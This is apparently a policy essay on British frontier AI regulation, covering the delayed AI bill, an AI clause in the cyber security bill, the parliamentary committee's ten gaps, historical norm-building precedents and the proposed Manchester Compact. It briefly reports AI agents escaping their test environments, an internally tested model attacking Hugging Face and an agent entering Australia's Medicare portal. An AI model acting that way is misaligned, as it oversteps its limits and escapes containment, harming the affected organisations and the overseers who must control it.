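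In its 2024 election manifesto, Labour went further and promised binding regulation for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In the King's Speech that July, the new government promised only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", and its list of bills included none on AI. In November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said a law would come within a year. It would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn AISI into an independent body.

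By February 2025 ministers had delayed the bill, reportedly to stay in line with the Trump administration. In June The Guardian reported a further delay of at least a year, because Kyle now wanted a larger bill that also covered copyright. The King's Speech of May 2026 contained no AI bill.

Andy Burnham had become prime minister by September 2026. Kanishka Narayan kept the AI brief and gained a seat at the cabinet table, which brought the subject closer to the prime minister. But the government had abolished the technology department, which had promised the bill, and divided its work among other departments.

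Liam Byrne wrote to Narayan on 16 September to ask about the government's approach. Narayan (2026) replied a week later that he had not sent cabinet colleagues a letter on AI regulation, and enclosed an article he had written for The Times. He said the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", which neither commits it to a bill nor rules one out.

Burnham followed the same pattern when he appeared before MPs on 30 November. He told them that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyber attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to Byrne's transcript. Yet *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), published that day, says only that he "asked" AI companies to be transparent and responsible, and offered them AISI's help with testing. The only law it promises is the cyber security bill.

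Each delay had a defensible reason. For instance, a law written in 2024 might have included little about agents that break out of their test environments. But ministers have blamed, in turn, an immature understanding of the risks, Washington, copyright and the need for global rules, and an outsider could reasonably expect them to find another reason next year. Blaming Washington probably damaged Britain's credibility most, because it gave companies reason to think that lobbying the White House could delay a British law.

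Britain has taken years to pass a technology law before and still enforced it. The government proposed a law on online harms in April 2019, Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in October 2023, and Ofcom began to enforce the Act's main duties in 2025, mostly against foreign companies. By that standard, a frontier AI law promised in 2024 is not yet unusually late. However, ministers published a draft of the Online Safety Bill two years after proposing it, and they have still not published a draft frontier AI bill.

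### The new clause in the cyber security bill

Instead, the government has tried to reach AI developers through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The bill updates rules from 2018 that require providers of essential services, such as energy, water and health care, to protect their computer systems. It extends them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) explains that a regulated organisation would have to report a serious incident within 24 hours and send a fuller account within 72. The bill also lets regulators impose duties on a "critical supplier", a company whose failure could seriously disrupt an essential service.

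On 12 October Narayan told Parliament that the government was considering how the bill could deal with AI cyber attacks and loss of control. He gave three examples: reporting near misses, reducing AI risks that spread across organisations, and investigating incidents so that others could learn from them. The government tabled its amendment a week later. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the government wanted to understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Secondary legislation, the detailed regulations that ministers make under an act, would follow consultation with industry.

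#### Which developers it could reach

Smith reads the clause much more broadly. She argues that if an energy company or data centre used an AI model, or built something on an open-weight one, the bill could cover both the model and its developer as critical suppliers. Ministers could then inspect the developer, order it to test its models, and impose sanctions if it refused.

On that reading the clause would cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, since at least one British hospital or power company almost certainly uses their models. It would probably miss a developer that sold only to consumers. The regulations would also have to settle whether inspectors could examine a model that a developer was still testing internally, like the one that attacked Hugging Face. If inspectors could not, the clause would miss the kind of accident that led ministers to propose it.

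#### Penalties for a company with no British office

As introduced in November 2025, the bill set the maximum fine for a serious breach at £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. For defying a ministerial direction on national security, the maximum was £17 million or 10%. If ministers applied the 4% ceiling to AI developers, Google's parent could face a fine of about $16 billion, more than it could under the EU's AI Act.

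Britain would struggle to collect such a fine from a company with no office or assets in the country, because American courts generally don't enforce foreign penalties. But ministers could regulate its British customers instead. *UK gov floats new essential services measures in Cyber Security and Resilience* (Woollacott, 2026) reported in August that the government was considering whether to forbid essential services to buy from risky vendors. British hospitals and water companies would have to obey such a ban wherever the vendor was based.

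Britain has accepted a large cost for security before. In July 2020 it told mobile networks to stop buying 5G equipment from the Chinese company Huawei by the end of the year and to remove what they had by the end of 2027. Ministers expected this to cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years. But the United States had pressed Britain to act, and US sanctions had made Huawei a less reliable supplier, whereas a ban on an American AI company would set Britain against the US government.

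#### Where the bill stands

Business Quarter reported on 28 November that the House of Commons had considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November and that the Lords would consider the Commons' changes on 7 December. So the bill was not yet law when Jonathan Reynolds gave his BBC interview on 6 December. Even after it becomes law, ministers will have to consult on and write the AI regulations before any developer has to do anything.

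Reynolds's interview also made it harder to tell what the clause is for. Smith reads the clause as letting ministers order developers to test their models. Reynolds then opposed a legal duty to have outsiders test models before release. These positions are compatible, since a developer's own tests are not outside tests and the clause need not apply before release. But a company's lawyers could easily conclude that the government wanted the power without intending to use it much.

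### The ten gaps that MPs found

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's report of 18 November came from eleven MPs from three parties, seven of them Labour. They concluded that decisions about acceptable risk must rest with the government, accountable to Parliament. The first two columns below list the ten gaps, with examples of each in practice. The last column gives an estimate of how far the cyber bill's clause might help if ministers used it fully.

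| Gap | What it means in practice | Would the clause help? |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions of harm and acceptable risk | Each company sets its own danger threshold | No |
| Legal powers to access models | AISI tests what companies choose to provide | Yes, for developers within the bill |
| Independent checks on safety claims | Google named no outside testers for Gemini 2.5 Pro at first | Partly |
| Controls on internal use, training and containment | OpenAI's agents escaped during internal testing | Doubtful |
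| Safety evidence before release | Companies can publish results weeks after a launch | Only if regulations set a deadline |
| Compulsory incident reporting | Ministers may learn of accidents from the news | Yes, for serious cyber incidents |
| Power to restrict or halt a model | Ministers can only ask a company to stop | Indirectly, through a ban on buying |
| Safeguards for irreversible release | Nobody can recall an open-weight model | Hardly |
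| Liability and redress | Victims must rely on general law | No |
| Protection for whistleblowers | British law can't protect an engineer in California | No |

The committee does not think any single law would fill all ten gaps. It suggests five approaches that would work together: targeted rules for known risks, a general legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for the public, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention. Its economic argument is that people won't adopt AI they don't trust, and that Britain could earn money by selling safety testing to other countries.

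To fill the seventh gap, Parliament would have to give somebody the power to halt a model. *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that in September the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a new oversight body "with teeth" to cover the whole AI supply chain. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports that peers asked that month for a narrower emergency power to shut down dangerous systems.

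A separate regulator could ease the officials' fear that companies would stop talking openly to AISI. British aviation already divides the work this way. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch investigates crashes without assigning blame or punishing anyone, so pilots and manufacturers can be fairly frank with it. The Civil Aviation Authority licenses airlines and can ground them. AISI could likewise test models and advise developers, while a regulator acted on the most serious findings. But companies would still know that a bad result might reach the regulator, so they would probably share somewhat less than they do today.

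The regulator would also need to act quickly. A power to halt a model for, say, 14 days while a court considered the case would be more useful than one that required a year of consultation, and companies would fear it less than an indefinite ban.

Governments normally reply to a committee report within two months, so the reply is due around 18 January 2027. Ministers do not have to accept anything in the report.

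### Why ministers prefer not to pass an AI bill

Narayan was defending an approach that two governments had followed for three years when he told the Labour conference that he would not pass a bill for its own sake. The medicines regulator is better placed than a general AI regulator to judge software that reads X-rays, and the Financial Conduct Authority understands lending. It makes sense to regulate how a model is used, because the same model may be harmless in one job and dangerous in another.

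Ministers also worry that a detailed law would soon be out of date. The EU chose its threshold of 10^25 computing operations in 2023 to single out a handful of exceptional models. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above it. British regulators can change their guidance in weeks, but Parliament might not find time to amend an AI act for years.

In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech at Imperial College London, Narayan (2026) promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but said the government would not look to law alone. He gave the example of Britain's early factory laws, which achieved little because nobody enforced them until 1833, when the government created an inspectorate with four inspectors for thousands of mills. His statement to Parliament that day included some evidence for putting expertise first. Two pilot programmes had used AI to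 find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in the software of 18 government departments without needing a new law.

He also pointed out that the government had legislated against other harms from technology. It had banned the use of AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent, and announced a social media ban for children under 16. Foreign companies dislike some of these rules, so Britain has shown that it will act against their wishes when voters can see the harm. Frontier AI is a harder test because the worst harms have not happened yet, while people would feel the loss of a popular model immediately.

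### The critics' replies

Sector regulators can control how a bank or hospital uses a model, but none of them is responsible for the model itself. If an agent escaped from a laboratory and attacked a website, for example, it would fall outside the remits of the health and financial regulators. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) also lists uncertain legal liability and a lack of effective remedies among the problems with existing protections. In a December 2025 debate transcribed by Westminster Brief, an MP who had worked at Ofcom said that regulators can audit services that people provide but have no comparable way to enforce the rules on AI tools.

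The worry about outdated laws applies much more to thresholds and technical lists than to general duties. Since 1974 British employers have had to protect their workers as far as is reasonably practicable. That duty has survived the arrival of computers and industrial robots because Parliament did not try to list every danger. The duty the MPs suggest, which would require AI developers to prevent harm, could work similarly, with regulators updating the guidance as models improved. But it would be vaguer than a fixed rule, and companies would want to know in advance how much they had to do to comply.

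Narayan's example from 1833 also supports his critics. Britain's earlier factory laws, which had no inspectors, had failed, but the four inspectors could enter a mill because the Factory Act of 1833 gave them the right to. AISI's staff of more than 100 are in effect inspectors, but no law gives them a similar right of access to AI firms.

The government has been readier to legislate on cyber security than on AI safety, as a peer complained in a Lords debate in June. According to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026), the peer compared AI to nuclear technology, which has civilian and military uses, but noted that early nuclear research took place in government laboratories, while private companies develop AI. The peer thought this partly explained why governments were squeamish about regulating AI.

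### The case that the new powers go too far

Smith objects that the government would gain sweeping powers over AI with almost no debate. The government introduced the clause at the last main stage for amendments, which left Parliament about a week to examine it. Like Reynolds, she fears for Britain's access to American models.

She has a strong point about scrutiny, because the most important decisions, such as which developers to cover and what to test, would come later in regulations. Parliament can usually accept or reject regulations but can't amend them, and the Commons last rejected a set in 1979. A future minister could use a vague inspection power to harass a company that had criticised the government, or to demand trade secrets with little connection to safety.

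Some in the security industry have a milder version of this concern. In *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026), Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks warned against "heavy-handed regulation that stifles UK competitiveness". But she also wanted the reporting duty to work, which she said would depend on which organisations it covered, how it defined an incident, and whether companies monitored their agents closely enough to notice one. OpenAI took months to detect and disclose that one of its agents had got into Australia's Medicare portal.

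Smith objects that the clause's broad wording would let ministers do almost anything. Those who want stricter rules should worry that it would also let ministers do nothing, because an optional power is much easier to abandon under American pressure than a duty. Parliament could answer both objections by specifying in the act which developers it covers, what inspectors may see, how quickly they must finish, and when ministers must act.

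### Which steps would persuade an outsider

| Step | Cost to a government that is bluffing | What an outsider can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Principles and speeches | Almost none | Very little |
| Money for testing and cyber defence | The money itself | Britain wants to understand and withstand the risks |
| A broad power to inspect developers | Small until ministers use it | Britain may act in an emergency |
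| Fixed duties, deadlines and an independent regulator | Public breaches and court cases if ministers back down | Britain probably means it |
| Restricting a popular model after a failed test | Angry users and a dispute with its home government | Britain does mean it |

The Prime Minister's Office says the latest budget provided £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, on top of an earlier £200 million. Few governments have spent comparable sums on testing. But the spending is weak evidence that Britain would enforce a rule against Google or OpenAI, because a government that never meant to restrict a model would still want safer hospitals.

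The clause is a stronger signal than the speeches, because ministers risked American displeasure by proposing it within weeks of regaining AISI's early access to models. The signal would be much stronger if they published draft regulations with dates and named the body that would enforce them. Passing the bill would not require them to do either.

What Britain must show to be credible depends on the audience. Consistently enforcing one modest rule may be enough to persuade the companies. Foreign governments considering a similar law would want to see the rule work without driving the companies away. Washington mainly needs to believe that threats won't make Britain drop the rule, which is the hardest of these to show.

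### Whether a weak law would be worse than none

Britain has already passed one technology law that it did not carry out. The Digital Economy Act 2017 required pornography websites to check users' ages. The government appointed a regulator, missed several start dates and abandoned the scheme in October 2019, which left websites that had paid for age checks worse off than those that had ignored the law. Parliament had to legislate again, and the checks did not become compulsory until July 2025.

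A weak AI law could do similar harm. Ministers could cite it whenever someone asked for a stronger one, and the next opportunity to legislate might be years away. An accident might also fall outside the law, much as OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face fell outside California's definition of an incident, and companies could then truthfully say they had complied with British law.

But weak laws can also improve. The four factory inspectors of 1833 could visit only a small share of the mills, but their reports gave Parliament evidence for the stricter acts that followed. Supporters of SB 53 likewise learned what to fix from its failure over Hugging Face.

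A narrow law that Britain enforced would therefore be better than none. Even if it only required developers to report serious incidents within a few days and fined those that did not, officials would learn from each report, and each fine would make the next threat more believable. A broad law that ministers never used would probably be worse than no law, because it would show the companies that Britain could act and had chosen not to. The cyber security bill could still become either, depending on the regulations.

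## Whether norms and coalitions can make up for size

Andy Burnham's government wants other countries to agree on AI safeguards before it introduces an AI law at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). It hopes to reach agreement in 2027, when Britain holds the G20 presidency. Britain is too small to force a deal, so it will have to persuade other governments or find a more powerful partner. It has done both before. Other countries copied its limit on embryo research, and in the 1980s it joined the United States in writing a standard for the world's banks.

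### How a norm spreads

The political scientists Finnemore and Sikkink divided the life of a norm into three stages in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998). In the first, a promoter they call a norm entrepreneur tries to persuade governments that some practice is wrong. Henry Dunant, a Swiss businessman, became one after he saw thousands of wounded soldiers lying untreated at the Battle of Solferino in 1859. His campaign led to the Red Cross and the first Geneva Convention. In the second stage, the cascade, governments adopt the norm because many others have and they don't want to look backward. In the third, people take the norm for granted, as they now do with votes for women in most of the world.

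A norm cascade begins at a tipping point. Before then, governments adopt a norm mostly for domestic political reasons, according to adambrown.info's summary, *Finnemore and Sikkink*. Afterwards, international pressure can be enough even where nobody at home is campaigning for the norm. Finnemore and Sikkink thought the tipping point rarely came before about a third of countries had joined, or about 64 of the UN's 193 members today. They also thought some countries mattered more than others, because a norm could not achieve its purpose without them.

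Canada showed in the 1990s how far a country can get in promoting a norm without being a great power. In October 1996 its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa by the end of the following year to sign a ban on anti-personnel mines. Canada had already suspended its own use of them, and campaign groups in dozens of countries were pressing their governments to meet the deadline. More than 120 governments signed in December 1997. The United States, Russia and China stayed out, but the ban still did a lot of good because many of the countries where mines were killing people had joined. In 2025 five European countries near Russia moved to leave the treaty because they wanted mines for their own defence.

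A norm on frontier AI could hardly work without the United States and China, even with sixty-four other signatories, because those two countries have nearly all the developers. A ban on landmines is different because it could work without the countries that have the largest armies.

adambrown.info accuses the two scholars of arguing in a circle, because they infer that a norm exists from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. If every laboratory that avoids some experiment had no wish to do it anyway, the norm explains nothing. Better evidence would be a case where somebody stopped doing something that they wanted to do and could legally have done.

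### The 14-day limit on embryo research

Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation, was born in England in 1978. Doctors could now create human embryos in a dish, and no law covered what else they might do with them. In 1982 the government asked a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to propose rules. In its 1984 report, the committee recommended allowing research on embryos under licence, but only for the first 14 days after fertilisation.

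At about 14 days, a faint line of cells called the primitive streak appears in the embryo and marks where the body will form. An embryo can split into twins before this but not normally afterwards, so some people regard the streak as the start of an individual. Others on the committee cared more that the embryo had no nervous system yet. Warnock did not need them to agree on a reason. She wanted a limit that anyone could check by counting days.

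An American ethics board had proposed the same limit in 1979, but the United States never made it law. In February 1985 British MPs voted 238 to 66 for a bill that would have banned embryo research altogether, but it ran out of time. Alarmed scientists and doctors set up a voluntary licensing body that year to inspect laboratories and hold them to Warnock's limit. In 1990 MPs voted 364 to 193 to let research continue. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act created a regulator, and anyone who keeps an embryo past the limit can go to prison for up to ten years.

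Spain put the 14-day limit on embryo research into law in 1988, before Britain did. Canada, Australia and Sweden followed, while China, India and Japan wrote the limit into official guidelines. At least a dozen countries had it in law by 2016. Britain did not press them to adopt it. Scientists abroad wanted a rule that would reassure the public and prevent a complete ban, and Britain offered one with published reasons and a working regulator.

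The norm held even when researchers came close to the limit. In 2016, teams in Cambridge and at Rockefeller University in New York kept human embryos alive for 12 or 13 days and then ended the experiments. The New York team could legally have continued, because American federal law limits public funding for such work but does not ban it. It stopped because its profession had accepted the limit.

But until those experiments, nobody could keep an embryo alive in a dish for much more than a week, so for three decades the limit barely restricted researchers. It began to weaken once it restricted their work. The International Society for Stem Cell Research dropped its ban on going past 14 days in 2021, and in 2024 the British regulator itself proposed extending the limit to 28 days.

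A norm like the 14-day limit on embryo research is much harder to apply to AI. A developer that holds back a model loses sales to its rivals, whereas no company was losing billions by ending embryo experiments on day 14. Inspectors can check the embryo limit by counting days, but nobody can say exactly when a model becomes dangerous. AI companies can profit from models they use only internally, while embryologists gain little from secret experiments because their careers depend on publishing. Governments may also fear that a rival could win a war with better AI, a fear that embryo research did not raise.

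Embryo research offers one encouraging parallel. The voluntary licensing body set up in 1985 inspected laboratories for five years before any law required it, and the later regulator built on its work. AISI could play the same part for frontier AI, though Parliament did eventually pass a law on embryo research.

### What Britain and America did about bank capital

A bank's capital is the money its owners stand to lose before its depositors do. If a bank has lent £100 million and £8 million of that is capital, it can lose £8 million and still repay what it owes. Capital is expensive, so a bank that holds less of it can lend more cheaply. A country that makes its banks safer by requiring more capital therefore risks sending their customers to foreign rivals.

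American regulators had this problem in the 1980s. Mexico announced in 1982 that it could not repay its foreign loans, and Congress soon told the regulators to make banks hold more capital. American banks complained that Japanese banks, which held much less, were taking their business. A committee of central bankers and supervisors had been meeting in Basel, Switzerland, for years, but its members could not agree even on what counted as capital.

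In January 1987, American and British regulators published a joint proposal on bank capital without waiting for other countries, and signalled that foreign banks in their markets would face the same standard. Japan's banks could not risk losing access to both New York and London. Japan joined within months, and in return its banks could count 45% of the unrealised gains on their shareholdings as capital. The Basel committee agreed on a common text that December, which became the Basel Accord in July 1988.

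The accord weighted each kind of asset by its risk and required capital of at least 8% of the weighted total. Business loans counted in full, home loans at half and the bonds of rich governments at zero. A bank with £100 million of each would need

0.08 × (100 + 50 + 0) = £12 million.

Quillin, who has studied the accord's politics, notes that more than 100 countries had implemented it by the late 1990s, though only twelve had negotiated it and no mechanism existed to enforce it. Regulators wanted to be seen applying it, and banks wanted to comply. This is close to the cascade that Finnemore and Sikkink describe, except that one of the countries that mattered most had agreed because of a threat.

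Britain could not have made that threat alone. London had more foreign banks than any other city, but much of their business there was in dollars and for customers abroad, so they could have moved it to Paris, Frankfurt or New York. Access to American customers was much harder to replace. But London was the obvious place for banks to go if they wanted to avoid the rules in New York, and Britain's participation removed that option. It also made the plan look less like an American demand.

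Britain also influenced the method. The Bank of England had been weighing banks' assets by risk since 1980, while American regulators had relied on a simpler ratio. So a smaller partner with a tested method can shape a standard even when most of the market power comes from the larger partner.

AISI gives Britain a tested method for AI, but Britain lacks a partner. In 1987 the US government wanted foreign banks to face the rules that Congress had forced on American ones, so it had a reason to recruit Britain. It has no such reason now, because American AI developers face no binding federal safety standard. If Congress passed one of the bills before it, those developers would probably want their foreign rivals to face the same rules, and a British draft agreement that was ready to sign could quickly become valuable.

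The threat of losing market access, which worked on Japan's banks, would work less well on Chinese developers. A bank has to be in New York to do business there, but people there can download Chinese models such as Kimi. Bank supervisors also had audited accounts to work from, and AI has nothing comparable yet.

### From Bletchley to Delhi

The AI summits are Britain's own recent attempt at promoting a norm.

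| Summit | Who backed the main text | What else came of it |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Britain, 27 other countries and the EU, including the United States and China | A plan for testing before release, without China, and the International AI Safety Report |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ten countries and the EU for the leaders' text, 27 and the EU for the ministers' text, China for neither | The companies' safety commitments and a network of national testing institutes |
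| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China and India but not the United States or Britain | A fund for AI in the public interest |
| Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States, China and Britain | Company promises to share data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages |

A host can get almost every country to sign a summit declaration that requires very little. The declarations became less specific about danger as more countries signed. At Bletchley, governments acknowledged that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The Paris declaration was mostly about access, jobs and the environment, and the Delhi declaration contained no binding commitments.

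Britain had started the summit series, so its refusal to sign the declaration in Paris was awkward. The government's stated reason was that the text was too weak on security and governance. It signed separate Paris agreements on sustainability and cyber security, and denied that it was following the United States, whose vice president had told the summit that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety".

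Britain's official reason for not signing the declaration is plausible, since the text contained little on the subjects Britain had put at the centre of the Bletchley summit. But a year later Britain signed the Delhi text, which was hardly more demanding and which the United States also signed. The wish to stay close to Washington probably had some influence on both decisions. A country that promotes a norm but follows Washington in this way will find it hard to persuade others that it is acting on principle.

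The parts of the summits that have lasted are those with staff and regular work. Scientists still produce the International AI Safety Report. The testing institutes still run joint exercises, though their network dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, with Britain as its coordinator.

The G7 shows how quickly a topic can disappear when the chair changes. Under Japan's presidency in 2023, its members drew up a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. Shamir and Khullar (2025) complain in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* that the governance of advanced models was mostly absent from discussions at the 2025 summit in Canada. Britain's G20 presidency will also last only one year, though it could hardly have hoped for a more helpful successor than South Korea, its partner in the Seoul summit, which takes over in 2028.

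### The Manchester Compact

Prime Minister Andy Burnham began to pitch Britain as an "honest broker" for a global AI agreement in September 2026, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. By the end of November he had named it the Manchester Compact, after the city where he will host the G20 summit in November 2027. Barker (2026) warns in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* that the timetable could shift dramatically, judging by Burnham's first four months in office.

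Burnham presented four principles to MPs on 30 November as a starting point. In Byrne's transcript, he says Britain has no "monopoly on the wisdom" and describes its role as convening. All four principles are easy to support in general terms. The table shows what each might require of a government that signed up to it, and where difficulties would first arise.

| Principle | What it might require | Where the trouble would start |
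|---|---|---|
| Control | Proof that people can notice a model misbehaving and stop it | No test for this has general acceptance |
| Transparency | Fast reporting of incidents by developers | OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face fell outside California's definition of an incident |
| Independent verification | Outside experts who check developers, perhaps from inside the laboratories | Britain's own business secretary opposes making outside tests a legal duty |
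| AI for good | Keeping dangerous models away from bad actors | Anyone can download an open-weight model |

AISI is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in mid-December, where Britain takes over the presidency. The details matter more than the principles. The Prime Minister's Office announced that Burnham had also offered AISI's expertise to other countries and set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs.

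At Osaka in 2019, G20 leaders, including Donald Trump, committed to a human-centred approach to AI, guided by principles such as transparency, safety and accountability. The G20 Research Group (2024), which tracks whether members keep their promises, describes those principles as non-binding. Another general statement would therefore be easy to get and would add little. A G20 compact would be new if it included something outsiders could check, such as a deadline for reporting incidents or a test that several governments had agreed to run.

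A G20 compact would also need every member's agreement, because the group works by consensus. The other members did adopt a declaration in Johannesburg in 2025 while the United States boycotted the summit. Burnham could get a compact the same way, but it would leave out the United States, which is home to all five laboratories in Epoch's table.

A more basic problem is that Britain is asking other countries to act before it has a frontier AI law of its own. By contrast, Parliament made the 14-day limit a criminal law while other countries were still deciding, Britain proposed to apply the bank capital standard to its own banks as well as foreign ones, and Canada stopped using mines before it asked others to. Burnham's third principle would also require more of governments than Bletchley did, because they would have to let outsiders into their companies' laboratories. Ministers can answer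 that Bletchley succeeded without a British law, but governments only had to attend and sign a statement.

On 6 December, Jonathan Reynolds told the BBC that having rules with nobody to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules, Constantin reported. His remarks didn't help, since foreign diplomats could fairly ask which of these situations Britain would be in if the compact failed.

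#### The king's principles

In September King Charles invited AI leaders to Dumfries House, and on 4 December the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private policy discussions, published the principles that grew out of the meeting. The foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) lists contributors from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon. The principles call for "prudence at the frontier", human accountability and a fair sharing of AI's benefits and burdens. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) adds that people should remain responsible for the decisions with the greatest consequences.

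Few hosts could have brought those companies together, and the king's invitation does not depend on who wins the next election. But the companies' staff contributed to the principles, which is a smaller step than a company signing them. The foundation does not intend the principles to prescribe a regulatory system, and they are looser than the commitments made in Seoul, which set a deadline for companies to meet. George Osborne, speaking for OpenAI, said that safety should set "the pace of progress", but the principles provide no way to show that the company has gone too fast.

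#### A compact or a convention

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants something firmer than a compact, which is a political promise that a new government can drop. It has asked for evidence on a global convention, a treaty that would bind a country under international law once the country had ratified it.

The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, proposes that governments first agree on broad aims and a way of making decisions, then negotiate separate protocols on urgent subjects, including public safety and security. Governments took this approach to protecting the ozone layer. The 1985 Vienna Convention committed them to little beyond cooperation, but two years later the Montreal Protocol limited ozone-depleting chemicals.

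The ozone case is encouraging because a few companies made most of the ozone-depleting chemicals, and the largest, DuPont, supported international limits in 1986, expecting to sell the substitutes. The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Britain, which had its own producer, ICI, did not lead in this case and resisted deep cuts at first.

A developer can't sell a substitute for a frontier model in the same way, though it could sell a safer model if customers could tell the difference. A framework convention also carries the risk that governments will sign the broad part and never finish the protocols. With a year as chair, Britain might do better to draft one narrow protocol, such as one on reporting incidents, and leave the framework until later.

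### The two countries that matter most

While Britain prepares for Manchester, the United States and China are already talking to each other. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the two countries agreed at a Beijing summit in May 2026 to hold new AI safety talks. Former American officials told Chow that such talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and weaknesses. In September, after Xi Jinping's visit to the United States, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents.

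The published accounts agree in substance, though the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name, and Beijing calls it AI. Both texts appear in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI (2026)*, and neither covers much. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody has explained which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

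Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, and according to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Both powers therefore already accept in words Burnham's core principle that humans must always retain control, but they haven't agreed to let anyone check whether they follow it.

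Nothing suggests that Britain had a part in any of this. It came closest three years ago at Bletchley, where it got both countries to sign the same text.

Britain has helped shape a deal between rival powers before. Harold Macmillan pressed President Kennedy for years to seek a ban on nuclear tests, and British negotiators joined the Americans and Soviets in Moscow to settle the partial ban of 1963. Britain had a seat partly because it had its own bomb. DeepMind doesn't give Britain an equivalent seat in talks on AI, because its owner, Google, is an American company that American officials can speak for.

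Sweden offers a more useful precedent. Although it had no nuclear weapons, it had good seismologists, and in 1976 it proposed an international group of scientists to work out how to detect underground nuclear tests. The group spent two decades designing and trying out a worldwide network of monitoring stations. When governments finally negotiated a complete test ban in the 1990s, they based its monitoring system on that work. The treaty has still not come into force, partly because the United States and China have signed but not ratified it. So a middle power's technicians can make it possible to check compliance with an agreement without being able to make the great powers accept it.

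AISI could similarly try to fill the gap that Berkowitz identifies. Its staff could draft a severity scale for AI incidents, with examples, and publish it for both governments to use or adapt. They could do this without access to secret models or permission from Washington. The nuclear industry has had such a scale since 1990, with levels from 1 to 7, and officials in rival countries use it to describe the same accident in the same terms.

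China may not regard Britain as an honest broker, however. Britain belongs to the Five Eyes, and AISI lost its early access to American models in the autumn at the White House's request. Officials in Beijing could reasonably conclude that AISI depends on American goodwill and that Washington can learn whatever AISI learns. They might be less suspicious of a proposal from Singapore or Switzerland. Britain could contribute the technical work and let one of them present the proposal, which would help the proposal but weaken Britain's claim to leadership.

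### What middle powers could pool

Eileen Donahoe, a former American diplomat, argued at the Delhi summit that middle powers and poorer countries could shape AI safety by combining their resources, markets and ideas for regulation. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* reports her argument and a more modest one from Mathias Cormann, the head of the OECD, who said the organisation's 2019 AI principles, which 50 countries have adopted, had made national rules more consistent.

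Countries would gain the most direct power over developers by pooling their markets. Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia have about 310 million people, and together with the EU their economies are roughly as large as America's. No leading developer could easily give up a market that large. A firm that would leave Britain over a costly rule would comply if a group this size adopted it, as with the coalition in the earlier worked example.

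The group would be hard to keep together. Each member would be better off if the others enforced the rule while it quietly got the newest models first. Washington could also draw members away one at a time with a trade deal or a promise of early access. Canada has already dropped a tax under such pressure, and in June Britain sought an exemption from the export controls for itself. A single departure can ruin a coalition that has only just enough weight.

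The EU has partly solved this problem, since its members can't drop the AI Act when an ally complains. A coalition built around the EU's rules would therefore be more stable than a new one. But the EU has already written those rules, and Britain has left the institutions that will revise them.

Several middle powers could threaten to withhold something that AI companies need. The Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, which contain German optics. Japanese companies supply most of the light-sensitive chemicals used in the process, and South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that sits beside AI processors. If these governments acted together, they could slow the growth of computing power everywhere, including in the United States.

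The middle powers that supply chips and chipmaking machines are very unlikely to withhold them to influence American safety rules. Japan and South Korea rely on American troops for their defence, and the Dutch machines contain American parts, which gives Washington some control over their sale. The chips that developers already own would also go on working, so companies and workers in the middle powers would suffer long before any laboratory ran short. Britain would add little to such a group, because its main asset, the chip designer Arm, belongs to a Japanese company. The suppliers might instead ask for guaranteed access to frontier models in return for reliable deliveries, which Washington would find easier to grant than a say over its safety rules.

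Shared testing would cost the least. If ten governments wanted a new OpenAI model tested, one institute could test its hacking ability, another its knowledge of biology and a third its behavior in languages other than English, and all ten governments would accept the results. Developers would have less to do than if each government asked for the model separately, and small countries would get evidence they could not afford to gather alone. AISI's Inspect software already lets institutes repeat one another's tests.

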